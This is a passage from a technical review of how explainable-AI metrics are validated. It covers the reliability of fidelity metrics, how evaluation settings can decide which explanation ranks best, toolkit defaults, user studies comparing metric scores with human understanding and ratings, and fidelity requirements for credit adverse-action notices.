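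For each of the two requirements, MetaQuantus computes two numbers. The first comes from a statistical test of whether the metric's scores have the same distribution before and after the disturbance. The second is based on ranking, and is the share of explanation methods that keep their rank after minor noise, or the share of scores that get worse after disruption. The overall result is the average of the four numbers, and the best possible value is 1.

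The table gives some of the results on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Ranges cover the tests on inputs and on weights.

| Metric | Overall | Ranks kept after minor noise | Scores worse after disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping (removal in order of importance) | 0.70 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.12–0.23 |
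| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.02–0.45 |
| Top pixel inside the object's outline | 0.54 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.03–0.20 |
| Randomization check | 0.70 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.54–0.72 |

In the ImageNet test, faithfulness correlation ranked explanation methods about as consistently as chance. After noise too small to change the prediction, each of the three methods kept its rank about one time in three, as it would if the ranks were shuffled at random. Some of this disagreement may be sampling error, since the formula uses random sets of pixels, but the method ranked first in a single run would still be arbitrary.

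The check on the object's outline hardly reacted to disruption. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the outline fills much of the image, the top pixel will usually fall inside it even if the explanation is poor. The check reacted more on a dataset with smaller outlines.

The overall result is harder to interpret. When two sets of scores differ only by random noise, the p-values of the statistical test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. A metric can therefore be unaffected by noise, as it should be, and still get 0.5 on that part. If it were perfect on the other three, its overall result would be about 0.88, so the fact that no metric reached 1 is weak evidence against them.

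The second requirement, that a metric's score get worse when noise scrambles the network, is also a problem. The experiment by Fel and colleagues shows that the explanation of the scrambled network can be as accurate as that of the original, so a fidelity score may correctly stay the same. A metric can also pass for the wrong reason. If scrambling reduces the probability of the original class from 0.9 to 0.1, removing pixels can lower it by at most 0.1, so a metric based on how much removal lowers the output gets worse regardless of the explanation's quality. The first requirement is the sounder test for fidelity metrics.

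Hedström and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and they state that a metric can be reliable without being valid. Shanklin and colleagues add that a metric can reliably measure one version of fidelity when a different version is needed.

### How settings can choose the winner

The same metric can be computed in many ways. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a widely used software library, list three choices that usually influence the results significantly: how features are perturbed, how the importance values are normalized, and whether their signs count. In the small model, whether explanation A, (4, 3, 1), or explanation B, (4, 4, 2), had the lower infidelity depended on the number of features reset. It can also depend on the baseline, the patch size and the normalization. The table gives the mean squared error of each explanation.

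| Setting | Error of A | Error of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature reset to 0 | 0.67 | 0 | B |
| Two features reset to 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | A |
| One feature reset, with a baseline of 1 for x3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | A |
| x1 reset alone, x2 and x3 reset together as a patch | 0 | 2 | A |
| One or two features reset to 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Tie |
| The same, after scaling both lists to add up to 8 | 0.67 | 1.01 | A |

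Someone who preferred B could report the first row, and someone who preferred A could report the second, third, fourth or last. Both could truthfully write that the explanation they preferred had lower infidelity.

In the third row, only the baseline changes. The input already has x3 = 1, so resetting x3 to 1 doesn't change the output. The metric penalizes B for implying a fall of 2, although that value was right for the baseline B used. Fel and colleagues mention the general risk that a metric's baseline favours explanation methods that use the same baseline. A comparison is therefore unfair to SHAP if SHAP uses average patients as its baseline and the metric uses zeros.

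The fourth row covers patch size. Removing a square of an image treats all its pixels as one unit, so the metric no longer tests how the explanation divides importance within the square. Tomsett and colleagues removed single pixels because choosing a patch size requires an assumption about the size of the features in the image. The share of the image that a patch covers also depends on resolution. One pixel is about 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, while a 9-by-9 patch is only 0.16% of a standard ImageNet image.

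The last two rows concern normalization. Scaling B's values to (3.2, 3.2, 1.6) gives them the right total, which helps if the metric resets all three features, but the predictions for single features are then no longer exact. Scaling would not change a correlation, so the same normalization can determine the result under one metric and have no effect under another.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, replacing removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed the top method from gradient times input to SHAP. With the edge detector included, α for the most-relevant-first score rose from 0.29 after removing 20 pixels to 0.48 after 100, so stopping early would have given a less consistent ranking.

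A researcher can bias a comparison towards her own method without being dishonest. Suppose six explanation methods are equally good and she tries ten independent settings, in each of which a random method comes first. The chance that hers comes first at least once is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. Real settings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a researcher who stops when the results look right will often find a setting that favours her method. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* warns that relying on one or a few metrics increases this risk of selection bias.

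### What toolkits standardize

Software can at least ensure that two groups run the same formula. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) describes Quantus as one of the most comprehensive toolkits, with over 30 metrics. *OpenXAI* (2022) standardizes more of the experiment by supplying datasets and models along with six explanation methods and eleven metrics for fidelity, stability and fairness. Researchers can then compare a new method with existing ones on the same models in a few lines of code.

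Shared code makes results comparable but doesn't make them valid. If everyone uses the same unsuitable baseline, they all get the same misleading ranking. A toolkit's defaults can also suit a different kind of problem from the user's. According to Quantus' guidelines, developers most often designed the metrics for image classification, and a default baseline of zero, for example, may not suit a patient's record.

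Users of Quantus choose the hyperparameters and decide what quality means for their task. According to its guidelines, the metrics' original developers have not verified the Quantus implementations. These are likely to differ from the originals, because many papers omitted the code, some settings or the formula.

The guidelines also warn that a metric may lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what its developers said it would. One example they give is using entropy to measure complexity. They also note that some seemingly objective metrics, such as those for continuity, depend on human expectations.

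### Evaluations that are harder to mislead

A researcher can reduce these problems by deciding what the explanation will be used for before running anything. If a lender wants to tell applicants which single fact counted most, the metric should reset one feature at a time, and the researcher should choose the baseline and normalization for the same purpose. Writing these choices down before seeing any scores prevents her from selecting them by their results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind explanations, such as the baseline and the distribution of perturbations. The same report should also include the metric's comparisons, assessment and aggregation.

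It is better to use several metrics than one, as Tomsett and colleagues, the Quantus guidelines and *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* all recommend. But three versions of pixel removal may share a flaw, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between metrics that work differently. When metrics disagree, the separate scores are more useful than their average, because an average hides which claim about the model failed. If the ranking of explanation methods also changes under other reasonable settings, the researcher should report that no method clearly won.

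Every comparison should include a random and a constant explanation. The random one shows how high an explanation can score without containing any information, which was 0.599 in the ResNet-50 results. The constant one reveals metrics, like those for continuity, that give a useless explanation a perfect score. For images, an edge detector is a good third control.

Scores also need uncertainty intervals, and the right interval depends on whether the score is used to compare methods on average or to judge a single explanation. Tomsett and colleagues found very narrow intervals for the average AOPC over 10,000 images, while scores for single images varied widely. Suppose one method beats another by an average of 0.01 over 10,000 images, and the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 0.006 to 0.014, so the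 first method clearly scores higher on average. But if the differences are roughly normal, it scores higher on only about 52% of individual images. A hospital choosing one method for all its patients can use the average, but a doctor can learn almost nothing from it about a single patient's explanation.

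## How metric scores compare with human ratings and understanding

The tests of validity so far compare metrics with one another or with deliberate changes to a model, without involving users. To replace a questionnaire, a metric must also agree with people. Few studies have collected both metric scores and human responses for the same explanations. These studies measure self-reports, performance, or both, and they often measure performance by forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. A metric may agree with one of these outcomes but not the other.

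### An experiment that controls correctness

Most comparisons score existing explanation methods and check whether people do better with the higher-scoring ones. Those methods also differ in colour, detail and layout, so a difference in human results could have many causes. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing explanations whose correctness they knew exactly.

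They generated curves of 200 time points by adding a 30-point peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) to a random walk. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily see which one determined the class. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the AI's classification. The "AI" always followed the peak-or-valley rule rather than using a trained model, so the correct explanation was known.

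In fully correct heatmaps, the highlighted region coincided with the added peak or valley. For the other conditions, Baer and colleagues moved the region sideways until it overlapped the feature by only 85%, 70% or 55%. The 70% condition required a shift of 9 points, less than 5% of the curve's width. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same. Even a fully correct heatmap did not reveal the answer, because it showed where to look but not whether the feature was a peak or a valley.

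The 200 participants were recruited from an online platform and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's classification of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard deviations and group sizes.

| Correctness | Participants | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
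|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.62–0.76 | 0.237 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.179 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.51–0.58 | 0.131 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.125 |

Accuracy was 0.146 lower with explanations at 70% correctness than with fully correct ones (95% interval 0.070 to 0.222), and 0.165 lower at 55% (0.090 to 0.240). Reducing correctness from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by 0.081 (0.019 to 0.142).

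The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive. People's accuracy was 0.066 lower at 85%, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017. The lower correctness might have done no harm, or it might have caused three extra errors in 20. Baer and colleagues consider differences of this size plausible between real explanation methods, so this comparison matters most to someone choosing between two good methods.

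Accuracy fell by only 0.019 between 70% and 55%, and a statistical test ruled out a fall of 0.10 or more. Baer and colleagues think the overall pattern suggests a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing that a fall of 0.10 would have put it well below 0.5. The curve may be flat there only because people who are nearly guessing can't get much worse.

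Participants also fell into two groups that the averages don't show. When the explanations were fully correct, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse. More than half the participants got fewer than 16 right even with fully correct explanations, so a high correctness score does not guarantee that a reader will understand the model.

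Good predictions did not guarantee understanding either. Participants also described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well with fully correct explanations, 12 described the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people wrote only about the highlighting, not the curve, for example that the AI looked at the "hot" areas.

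This experiment is close to a best case for fidelity metrics, because Baer and colleagues set the correctness instead of estimating it. A formula that estimates the same overlap with some error would probably predict performance less well. The result may not carry over to metrics that perturb the input, which can measure a different kind of correctness. The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or misleading.

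### Self-reports in the same experiment

The participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The share fell to 40% at 70% correctness. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although hardly anyone could predict the AI's decisions. Average ratings therefore fell with correctness, as expected, but less than performance did.

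Among people who saw fully correct explanations, those who rated the explanations higher tended to predict more accurately, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 across the five ratings. In the other groups, most correlations were near zero. The exceptions were helpfulness ratings, at 0.25 in the 85% group and 0.22 in the 55% group, which Baer and colleagues attribute to chance. They conclude that self-reports tracked accuracy only when explanations were fully correct.

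Chance explains part of this pattern. If everyone guessed on 20 questions, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.11. The standard deviations in the 70% and 55% groups were 0.131 and 0.125, so most of the differences between those participants were due to luck, which no questionnaire could have predicted. The 85% group is better evidence because its scores varied more, and most ratings were still almost uncorrelated with them. However, with 51 people, the 95% interval is roughly 0.18 to 0.63 for a correlation of 0.43 and −0.28 to 0.28 for a correlation of zero. These intervals overlap, and Baer and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

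### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) directly compared metric scores with human ratings of counterfactual explanations, which show a change to the input that would alter the prediction. The models predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, how obese a person was, or whether a patient had heart disease.

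A single method generated the counterfactuals, and Liedeker and colleagues selected 85 that covered a wide range of metric scores. They used seven metrics:

- **Sparsity** counts the changed features.
- **Proximity** adds up the size of the changes.
- **Closeness** is the distance from the altered input to similar records in the training data.
- **Diversity** measures how independent the changed features are of one another.
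- **Oracle score** is high when a second model also assigns the altered input to the new class.
- **Trust score** compares the distance to the nearest other class with the distance to the new one.
- **Completeness** is the share of the importance of the top five features, by SHAP value, that belongs to features the counterfactual changed.

The 167 participants, also recruited online, each rated 12 explanations, so every explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. For each explanation, participants answered five questions about whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The average of the five answers was the combined quality score.

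Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score, at 0.31. The trust score therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1.

Those figures look worse than the results for single datasets because opposite patterns cancel out. For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness correlated negatively (−0.38 to −0.64) with the ratings of detail and satisfaction and with the combined score. For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52) with several ratings. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. A researcher could not have used the mushroom results for diversity to predict the obesity results.

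Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. This interpretation depends on the direction of the rating scale, on which 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no". The average ratings they publish use that scale, and they do not mention reversing it before calculating the correlations. If they didn't reverse it, participants preferred larger changes to the mushrooms, and the trust score was higher for explanations that people liked less. The correlations would be the same size either way, so the finding that they are mostly weak and vary between datasets would not change.

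Several weak metrics might still predict ratings well together. Liedeker and colleagues tested all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of predictive model, and measured

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always predicting the average rating).

R² is 1 for a perfect model and negative when the average rating would have been a better prediction. Linear regression had a mean R² of −1.25. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best but still had a mean of −0.47. Liedeker and colleagues present one example in detail, predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations. The 127 random forests in that example averaged 0.07, and the best reached 0.33, partly by luck because it was the highest of so many attempts.

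This failure is weaker evidence than it seems because each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, and the test trained each model on four fifths of them. A regression with seven predictors and 20 or 24 examples will usually fit the noise, even if the predictors contain useful information. The result shows that this is too little data to build a reliable formula. More ratings of more explanations might give a different result.

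Liedeker and colleagues also calculated that their sample for one dataset was large enough to detect only strong correlations, of 0.5 or more, with 80% probability. With 25 explanations, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time. They argue that such a weak correlation would have little practical use anyway. This is reasonable for a metric meant to replace ratings, but it leaves open whether moderately useful metrics exist.

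The study also covered only lay users and one way of generating counterfactuals, so its results may not apply to doctors or to feature attributions. It can't test fidelity because every counterfactual was valid, meaning that the described change did alter the model's prediction. The accuracy question was about the model's prediction, so a fifth of the combined score isn't about the explanation.

### Three saliency methods compared in three ways

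*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation on ratings, performance and metric scores in one study. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method whose maps mostly show the edges of objects. The 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method.

The participants judged an image classifier on 12 classes of photograph. For each class, they saw three photographs with their saliency maps and estimated what percentage of that class the model classified correctly. They also predicted which of six further photographs it would get right. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust. The table includes three of the seven metrics that Kares and colleagues calculated for the maps. The last, the energy pointing game, is the share of a map's importance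 that falls inside boxes drawn around the object.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points (low is good) | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs (low) | **37%** | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion (high) | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (low) | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
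| Energy pointing game (high) | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |
| Metrics on which the method was best, out of seven | 2 | **4** | 1 |

The three kinds of evaluation would lead to different choices. Ratings of satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between methods, so they gave no reason to prefer one. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics, but people performed best with Grad-CAM. They estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either other method, but when they predicted single photographs, its advantage was significant only over LIME. People performed poorly with every method, given that guessing would produce an error rate of 50%.

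The way the maps were displayed may have affected the result. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and Guided Backpropagation had no photograph behind it. Researchers commonly display these maps this way, and all participants could also see the original photograph above the map. But the Grad-CAM group didn't have to match the map to a separate photograph, which may have helped them regardless of the map's quality.

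Kares and colleagues also tested whether metric scores predicted performance across classes within each method. The relationship was significant for 12 of the 21 combinations of metric and method. They report that 5 of these were in the expected direction and 7 in the opposite direction. Better deletion scores were associated with more accurate estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as were better pointing-game scores for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Surprisingly, maps that changed more under small changes to the photograph were associated with better estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME.

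Two of the seven unexpected results probably come from a misread scale. Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as a sign of a concise map, but the Quantus metric they used is a Gini index, which is higher for more concentrated maps. If higher scores mean more concise maps, Guided Backpropagation has the most concise maps by both sparseness and entropy, and it is best on five metrics instead of four. Of the significant results, seven are then expected and five unexpected.

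The significance tests are doubtful. Each method has only one average metric score per class, 12 in all, but the analysis uses several hundred answers per method. The analysis allows for some participants being better than others, but not for some classes being harder to judge. If people overestimate the model's accuracy on one class for reasons unrelated to the maps, everyone's error on that class will appear to support or contradict a metric. The signs of these relationships may therefore differ in a study with other photographs.

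### Earlier studies with images

The first large comparisons were also correlational and used photographs. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured how well people and an image classifier performed together. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, the metric scores were unrelated to this performance. Participants often succeeded even when the maps located the object badly, probably because they could recognize the object themselves.

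*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) used forward simulation. Participants studied photographs with saliency maps and the model's outputs, then used the maps to predict its outputs for new photographs. According to Baer and colleagues, the study found no clear link between correctness metrics and how well people predicted the outputs across several image tasks. On some datasets, people did worse with the more correct explanations, possibly because these were also more complex.

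Metrics and people may agree about a very bad explanation even if they disagree about which of several reasonable ones is best. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments on saliency maps, describes a control condition used by Colin and colleagues in which the maps did not depend on the AI. It notes that participants predicted the AI's behavior worse with these maps than with no explanation, and that real saliency maps were more helpful. A sound fidelity metric would also rate the real maps above the controls.

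An even earlier experiment shows that people may misread saliency maps. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used image models for which the researchers knew roughly which of two concepts mattered more. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from two methods and chose the more important concept. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Whenever one method's maps led people to the right concept, the other's led them to the wrong one.

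### Studies that report agreement

*A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2026) claims that a fidelity metric, the EPC score, agrees with human judgement. The metric measures the gap between a model's accuracy after removing its least important features and its accuracy after removing the most important ones. It combines the gaps for different shares of removed features into a single number, which is close to 1 for a nearly ideal explanation.

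For a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, integrated gradients scored 0.92 on EPC, gradient times input 0.80, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance backwards through the network, 0.79. Oliva and Lago-Fernández then measured how often each word was among the five most or five least important in a review. They compared the result with AFINN, a list of English words that people have rated from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). The correlations were 0.65, 0.61 and 0.58 respectively, the same order as the EPC scores.

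Two rankings of three methods will match by chance one time in six. The comparison's fourth method adds nothing, because on this model it gives the same explanations as gradient times input. The correlations differ by only 0.03 or 0.04, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The correlations also exclude words that were rarely among the most or least important.

More importantly, nobody in this study read an explanation. AFINN records what people think of words in general, so the comparison measures agreement with domain knowledge, which can penalize a correct explanation. The most important word under integrated gradients was "7", presumably from reviews that rate a film 7 out of 10. This is a sensible clue for the model to use, but AFINN scores it 0. The study's result suggests that when a model classifies sentiment much as people do, explanations with higher fidelity scores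 contain more emotional words. Oliva and Lago-Fernández also report agreement with regions that annotators marked in photographs, and the same objection applies.

Stronger evidence of agreement comes from experiments with explanations that are plainly wrong. Baer and colleagues describe one by Morrison and others (2024), in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Deliberately incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially non-experts. Spitzer and others found a similar effect for architectural styles, and it persisted when participants later worked without the AI. Any reasonable fidelity score should distinguish such explanations from correct ones. But these experiments measured task performance, so the incorrect explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI without changing their understanding of it.

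Researchers can also train a metric to agree with people, which is the most direct way to replace ratings. Kazmierczak (2026), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, presents a dataset of human judgements about saliency maps and concept-based explanations, and a score trained on it to predict people's preferences. Kazmierczak claims that the score is aligned with human perception. Because the score learned this agreement from people's answers, it should be tested on new users, tasks and types of explanation. Even if the agreement holds, the score will reproduce any preference people have for plausible explanations that misdescribe the model.

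### Why the agreement is weak

In some studies, the explanations differ too little in score for people to notice. Grad-CAM and LIME had deletion scores of 0.1273 and 0.1277 in the study by Kares and colleagues, so deletion could hardly have predicted that people would do better with Grad-CAM. Small effects require large samples. If the true difference between 85% and 100% correctness were the 0.066 that Baer and colleagues observed, they would have needed roughly 125 participants per group, instead of 51, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A study that compares several good methods with 50 people each will often find no difference, even if fidelity affects understanding.

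How the maps are displayed is another possible cause, since a method with excellent scores may produce maps that are hard to read. Comparisons of existing methods can't separate this effect from fidelity. Baer and colleagues kept the appearance constant and did find an effect of correctness. For future work, Kares and colleagues suggest placing all three types of map over the same photograph, which would test this explanation.

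Intuition can hide an effect in the same way. Someone who sees a clear photograph of a dog will expect the model to recognize it, whatever the map highlights. If people can do the task without the explanation, its quality can't make much difference. Baer and colleagues prevented this by using abstract curves. However, their experiment differs from the image studies in several ways, including the known correctness, the constant display and the unfamiliar data, so comparing the results doesn't show which difference mattered. Researchers could find out by varying both correctness and the familiarity of the material in one experiment.

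Noise in the ratings also weakens correlations, by an amount that researchers can estimate. If the metric has no random error of its own, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings),

where reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that is not noise. With a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. To make it appear as 0.1, the reliability would have to be as low as 0.04.

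In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, participants agreed little with one another and their average ratings were only modestly reliable, so noise probably weakened the correlations. But noise shrinks a correlation without reversing it, so it can't explain why diversity correlated negatively with ratings of mushroom explanations and positively with ratings of obesity explanations. Differences between the datasets, or in what people wanted from the explanations, are more likely causes. Performance scores are noisy too, and participants in the study by Baer and colleagues scored close to chance.

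The remaining possibility is that the metric and the human outcome measure different concepts. The two explanations of the small model show how this can happen even with perfect measurement. Explanation B predicts the output better when one feature is set back to zero, but explanation A does better on average when two are. An infidelity score for single features would therefore correctly predict which explanation helps people more in a forward simulation task about one feature, but would pick the wrong one for a task about pairs. We can expect a metric to agree with forward simulation only when both use the same changes to the input.

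The gap is wider for self-report. A participant's rating can reflect fidelity only if she has clues to it, such as whether her predictions turned out to be right. Baer and colleagues gave participants that feedback in practice trials, but a typical questionnaire about a single force plot doesn't provide it.

Their experiment gives the clearest evidence that better formulas would not remove the whole gap. They knew exactly how correct the explanations were, kept the display constant and gave people no useful intuitions, yet fewer than half of the participants with perfect explanations predicted the AI well. The reason these participants did better than the rest is unknown. It may have been effort, difficulty with the heatmap format, or the step from seeing where the AI looked to working out its rule. A fidelity metric could not detect any of these from the explanation.

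The studies by Liedeker et al. and Kares et al. can show that particular metrics failed to predict particular human results, but not why. The table lists the main comparisons, with separate rows for self-report and performance where a study measured both.

| Study | Explanation type | Metric | Human outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | Heatmaps on synthetic curves | Known overlap with the right region | Forward simulation | Lower accuracy at 70% and 55% than at 100%; 85% against 100% inconclusive |
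| Baer and colleagues | Heatmaps on synthetic curves | Known overlap with the right region | Self-reported understanding and quality | Ratings fell modestly with correctness; they tracked accuracy only at 100% |
| Liedeker and colleagues | Counterfactuals for tabular data | Seven counterfactual metrics | Five ratings of quality | Mostly weak correlations that varied by dataset; combinations predicted poorly |
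| Kares and colleagues | Saliency maps from three methods | Seven metrics, including deletion and insertion | Satisfaction and trust | No significant differences in ratings, although metric scores differed |
| Kares and colleagues | Saliency maps from three methods | Seven metrics, including deletion and insertion | Estimating and predicting the model's accuracy | Best performance with Grad-CAM; best scores for Guided Backpropagation |
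| Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen | Saliency maps | Automatic scores, including localization | Performance of people and AI together | No relationship |
| Colin and colleagues | Saliency maps | Correctness metrics | Forward simulation | No clear link; negative on some datasets |
| Oliva and Lago-Fernández | Word importance in film reviews | EPC score | None; a word list rated by people | Same order for three distinct methods |
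| Kazmierczak | Saliency maps and concept-based explanations | Score trained on human judgements | Preferences | Claimed alignment, which the score was trained to achieve |

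## When a metric can replace a questionnaire

In the 2023 example by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, a researcher uses two formulas, the sensitivity axiom and covariate homogeneity, to compute explanation power and form of cognitive chunks, and uses questionnaires only for curiosity and understanding. Nobody seems to have since tested with users whether these formulas can replace the questionnaires. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' 2025 healthcare review did not test formulas. Baer et al. and Liedeker et al. compared explanation quality with people's responses, but neither study included these two formulas.

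Doshi-Velez and Kim accept evaluation without people under several conditions, but only earlier validation with people provides evidence about users. A team with an immature method has a good reason to postpone its user study, but its metric scores do not show how users would have answered. Doshi-Velez and Kim also note that once a proxy has a formula, the remaining work is optimization. This makes a weak proxy more harmful, because optimization favors whatever scores well, such as giving the same explanation for every input if the formula measures continuity.

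How much evidence a metric needs depends on what the property describes. Fidelity describes how the explanation relates to the model, relevance to the task describes a user's perception, and trust describes part of a user's experience.

### Facts about the model

Users can't observe fidelity, so if a questionnaire asks about it, they can only say whether the explanation looks right. Relying on their answers is risky. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

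The law requires some explanations to be accurate. In the United States, a lender that rejects a credit application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. This duty goes back to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a rule called Regulation B implements it. According to the official interpretation, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". The regulator said in 2022 that this requirement applies equally to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but a 2026 revision of Regulation B left the requirement in place.

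A rejected applicant may find the reason "short credit history" clear and plausible even if the model rejected her for something else. A survey of applicants would not reveal the error, so the lender has to choose a way to compare the stated reason with the model.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors that applicants can recognize and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. Shapley values divide the difference between the two scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices with k reasons, this procedure ranks all possible notices in the same order as a fidelity metric:

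Faith(N) = correlation between Δ(D) and |N ∩ D| / k.

N is the set of factors in the notice, D is a group of factors reset to the reference profile, and Δ(D) is the resulting fall in the applicant's risk score. The correlation covers every group except the empty and full ones, and each very small or very large group gets more weight than a medium-sized one. A notice scores well if resetting more of its factors tends to lower the risk score more.

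Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this ranking conflicts with the applicant's interests. A short credit history and high utilization (heavy use of available credit) together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley shares are 2 each for short history and high utilization, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. The table compares this notice with two other possible notices, using figures calculated from the example.

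| Reasons in the notice | Faith(N) | Average fall from correcting one factor alone | Fall from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **0.69** | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Utilization, delinquency | 0.60 | 3.5 | **7** |
| Utilization, short history | 0.43 | **4** | 4 |

Each notice is best by one standard. If the utilization figure is a mistake in the applicant's records, the bank's notice gives her no reason to check it, although correcting it would help her more than correcting either listed factor. Shanklin and colleagues criticize the procedure for this because the notices are also meant to help people find errors and improve their applications. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a flaw. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither problem any weight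 for it.

The reference profile is easier to choose. The notice explains why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the regulator's own examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. Suppose an applicant has eight years of credit history, like most people who barely pass, while the favourable profile has twenty. Her credit history would count as a reason for the rejection only if she were compared with the favourable profile.

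A metric is therefore the right way to measure fidelity, though the lender has to justify the metric's settings. The metric can't show whether applicants understand the notice, so the lender should test the wording on people.

### Perceptions of the explanation

When the property being measured is a perception, a metric can at most predict the user's answer. Researchers need to test that prediction on the same task, with the same kind of users and the same display, because changing any of these can change the answer without changing the score.

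Buçinca and colleagues found a change of this kind between two tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals and explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four similar meals and left participants to draw their own conclusions. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. In one experiment, participants predicted the AI's answer, and the analysis covered 183 of them. In the other, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help.

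People trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals in the experiment where they predicted the AI's answer, but trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients in the one where they made their own decisions. The explanations were almost identical in the two experiments, apart from some wording about the AI's recommendation. A formula applied to their content would probably rank the two types in the same order both times, so it would be wrong about users' preferences in one experiment.

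A metric can also fail when the topic of the explanations changes. In the study by Liedeker et al., diversity correlated with ratings in opposite directions for mushroom and obesity explanations. Changing the display is at least as risky for an abstraction-level score, which does not take the display into account.

Validating a metric requires running the questionnaire it is meant to replace, so a hospital planning a single study saves nothing by validating a metric first. Validation can be worthwhile for a team that wants to compare hundreds of versions of an explanation for the same staff, task and display.

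### How strong the agreement has to be

A statistically significant correlation between a metric and users' ratings may still be too weak to be useful. Suppose a researcher picks two explanations at random and uses the metric to decide which one users would rate higher. If scores and ratings follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, she is right with probability

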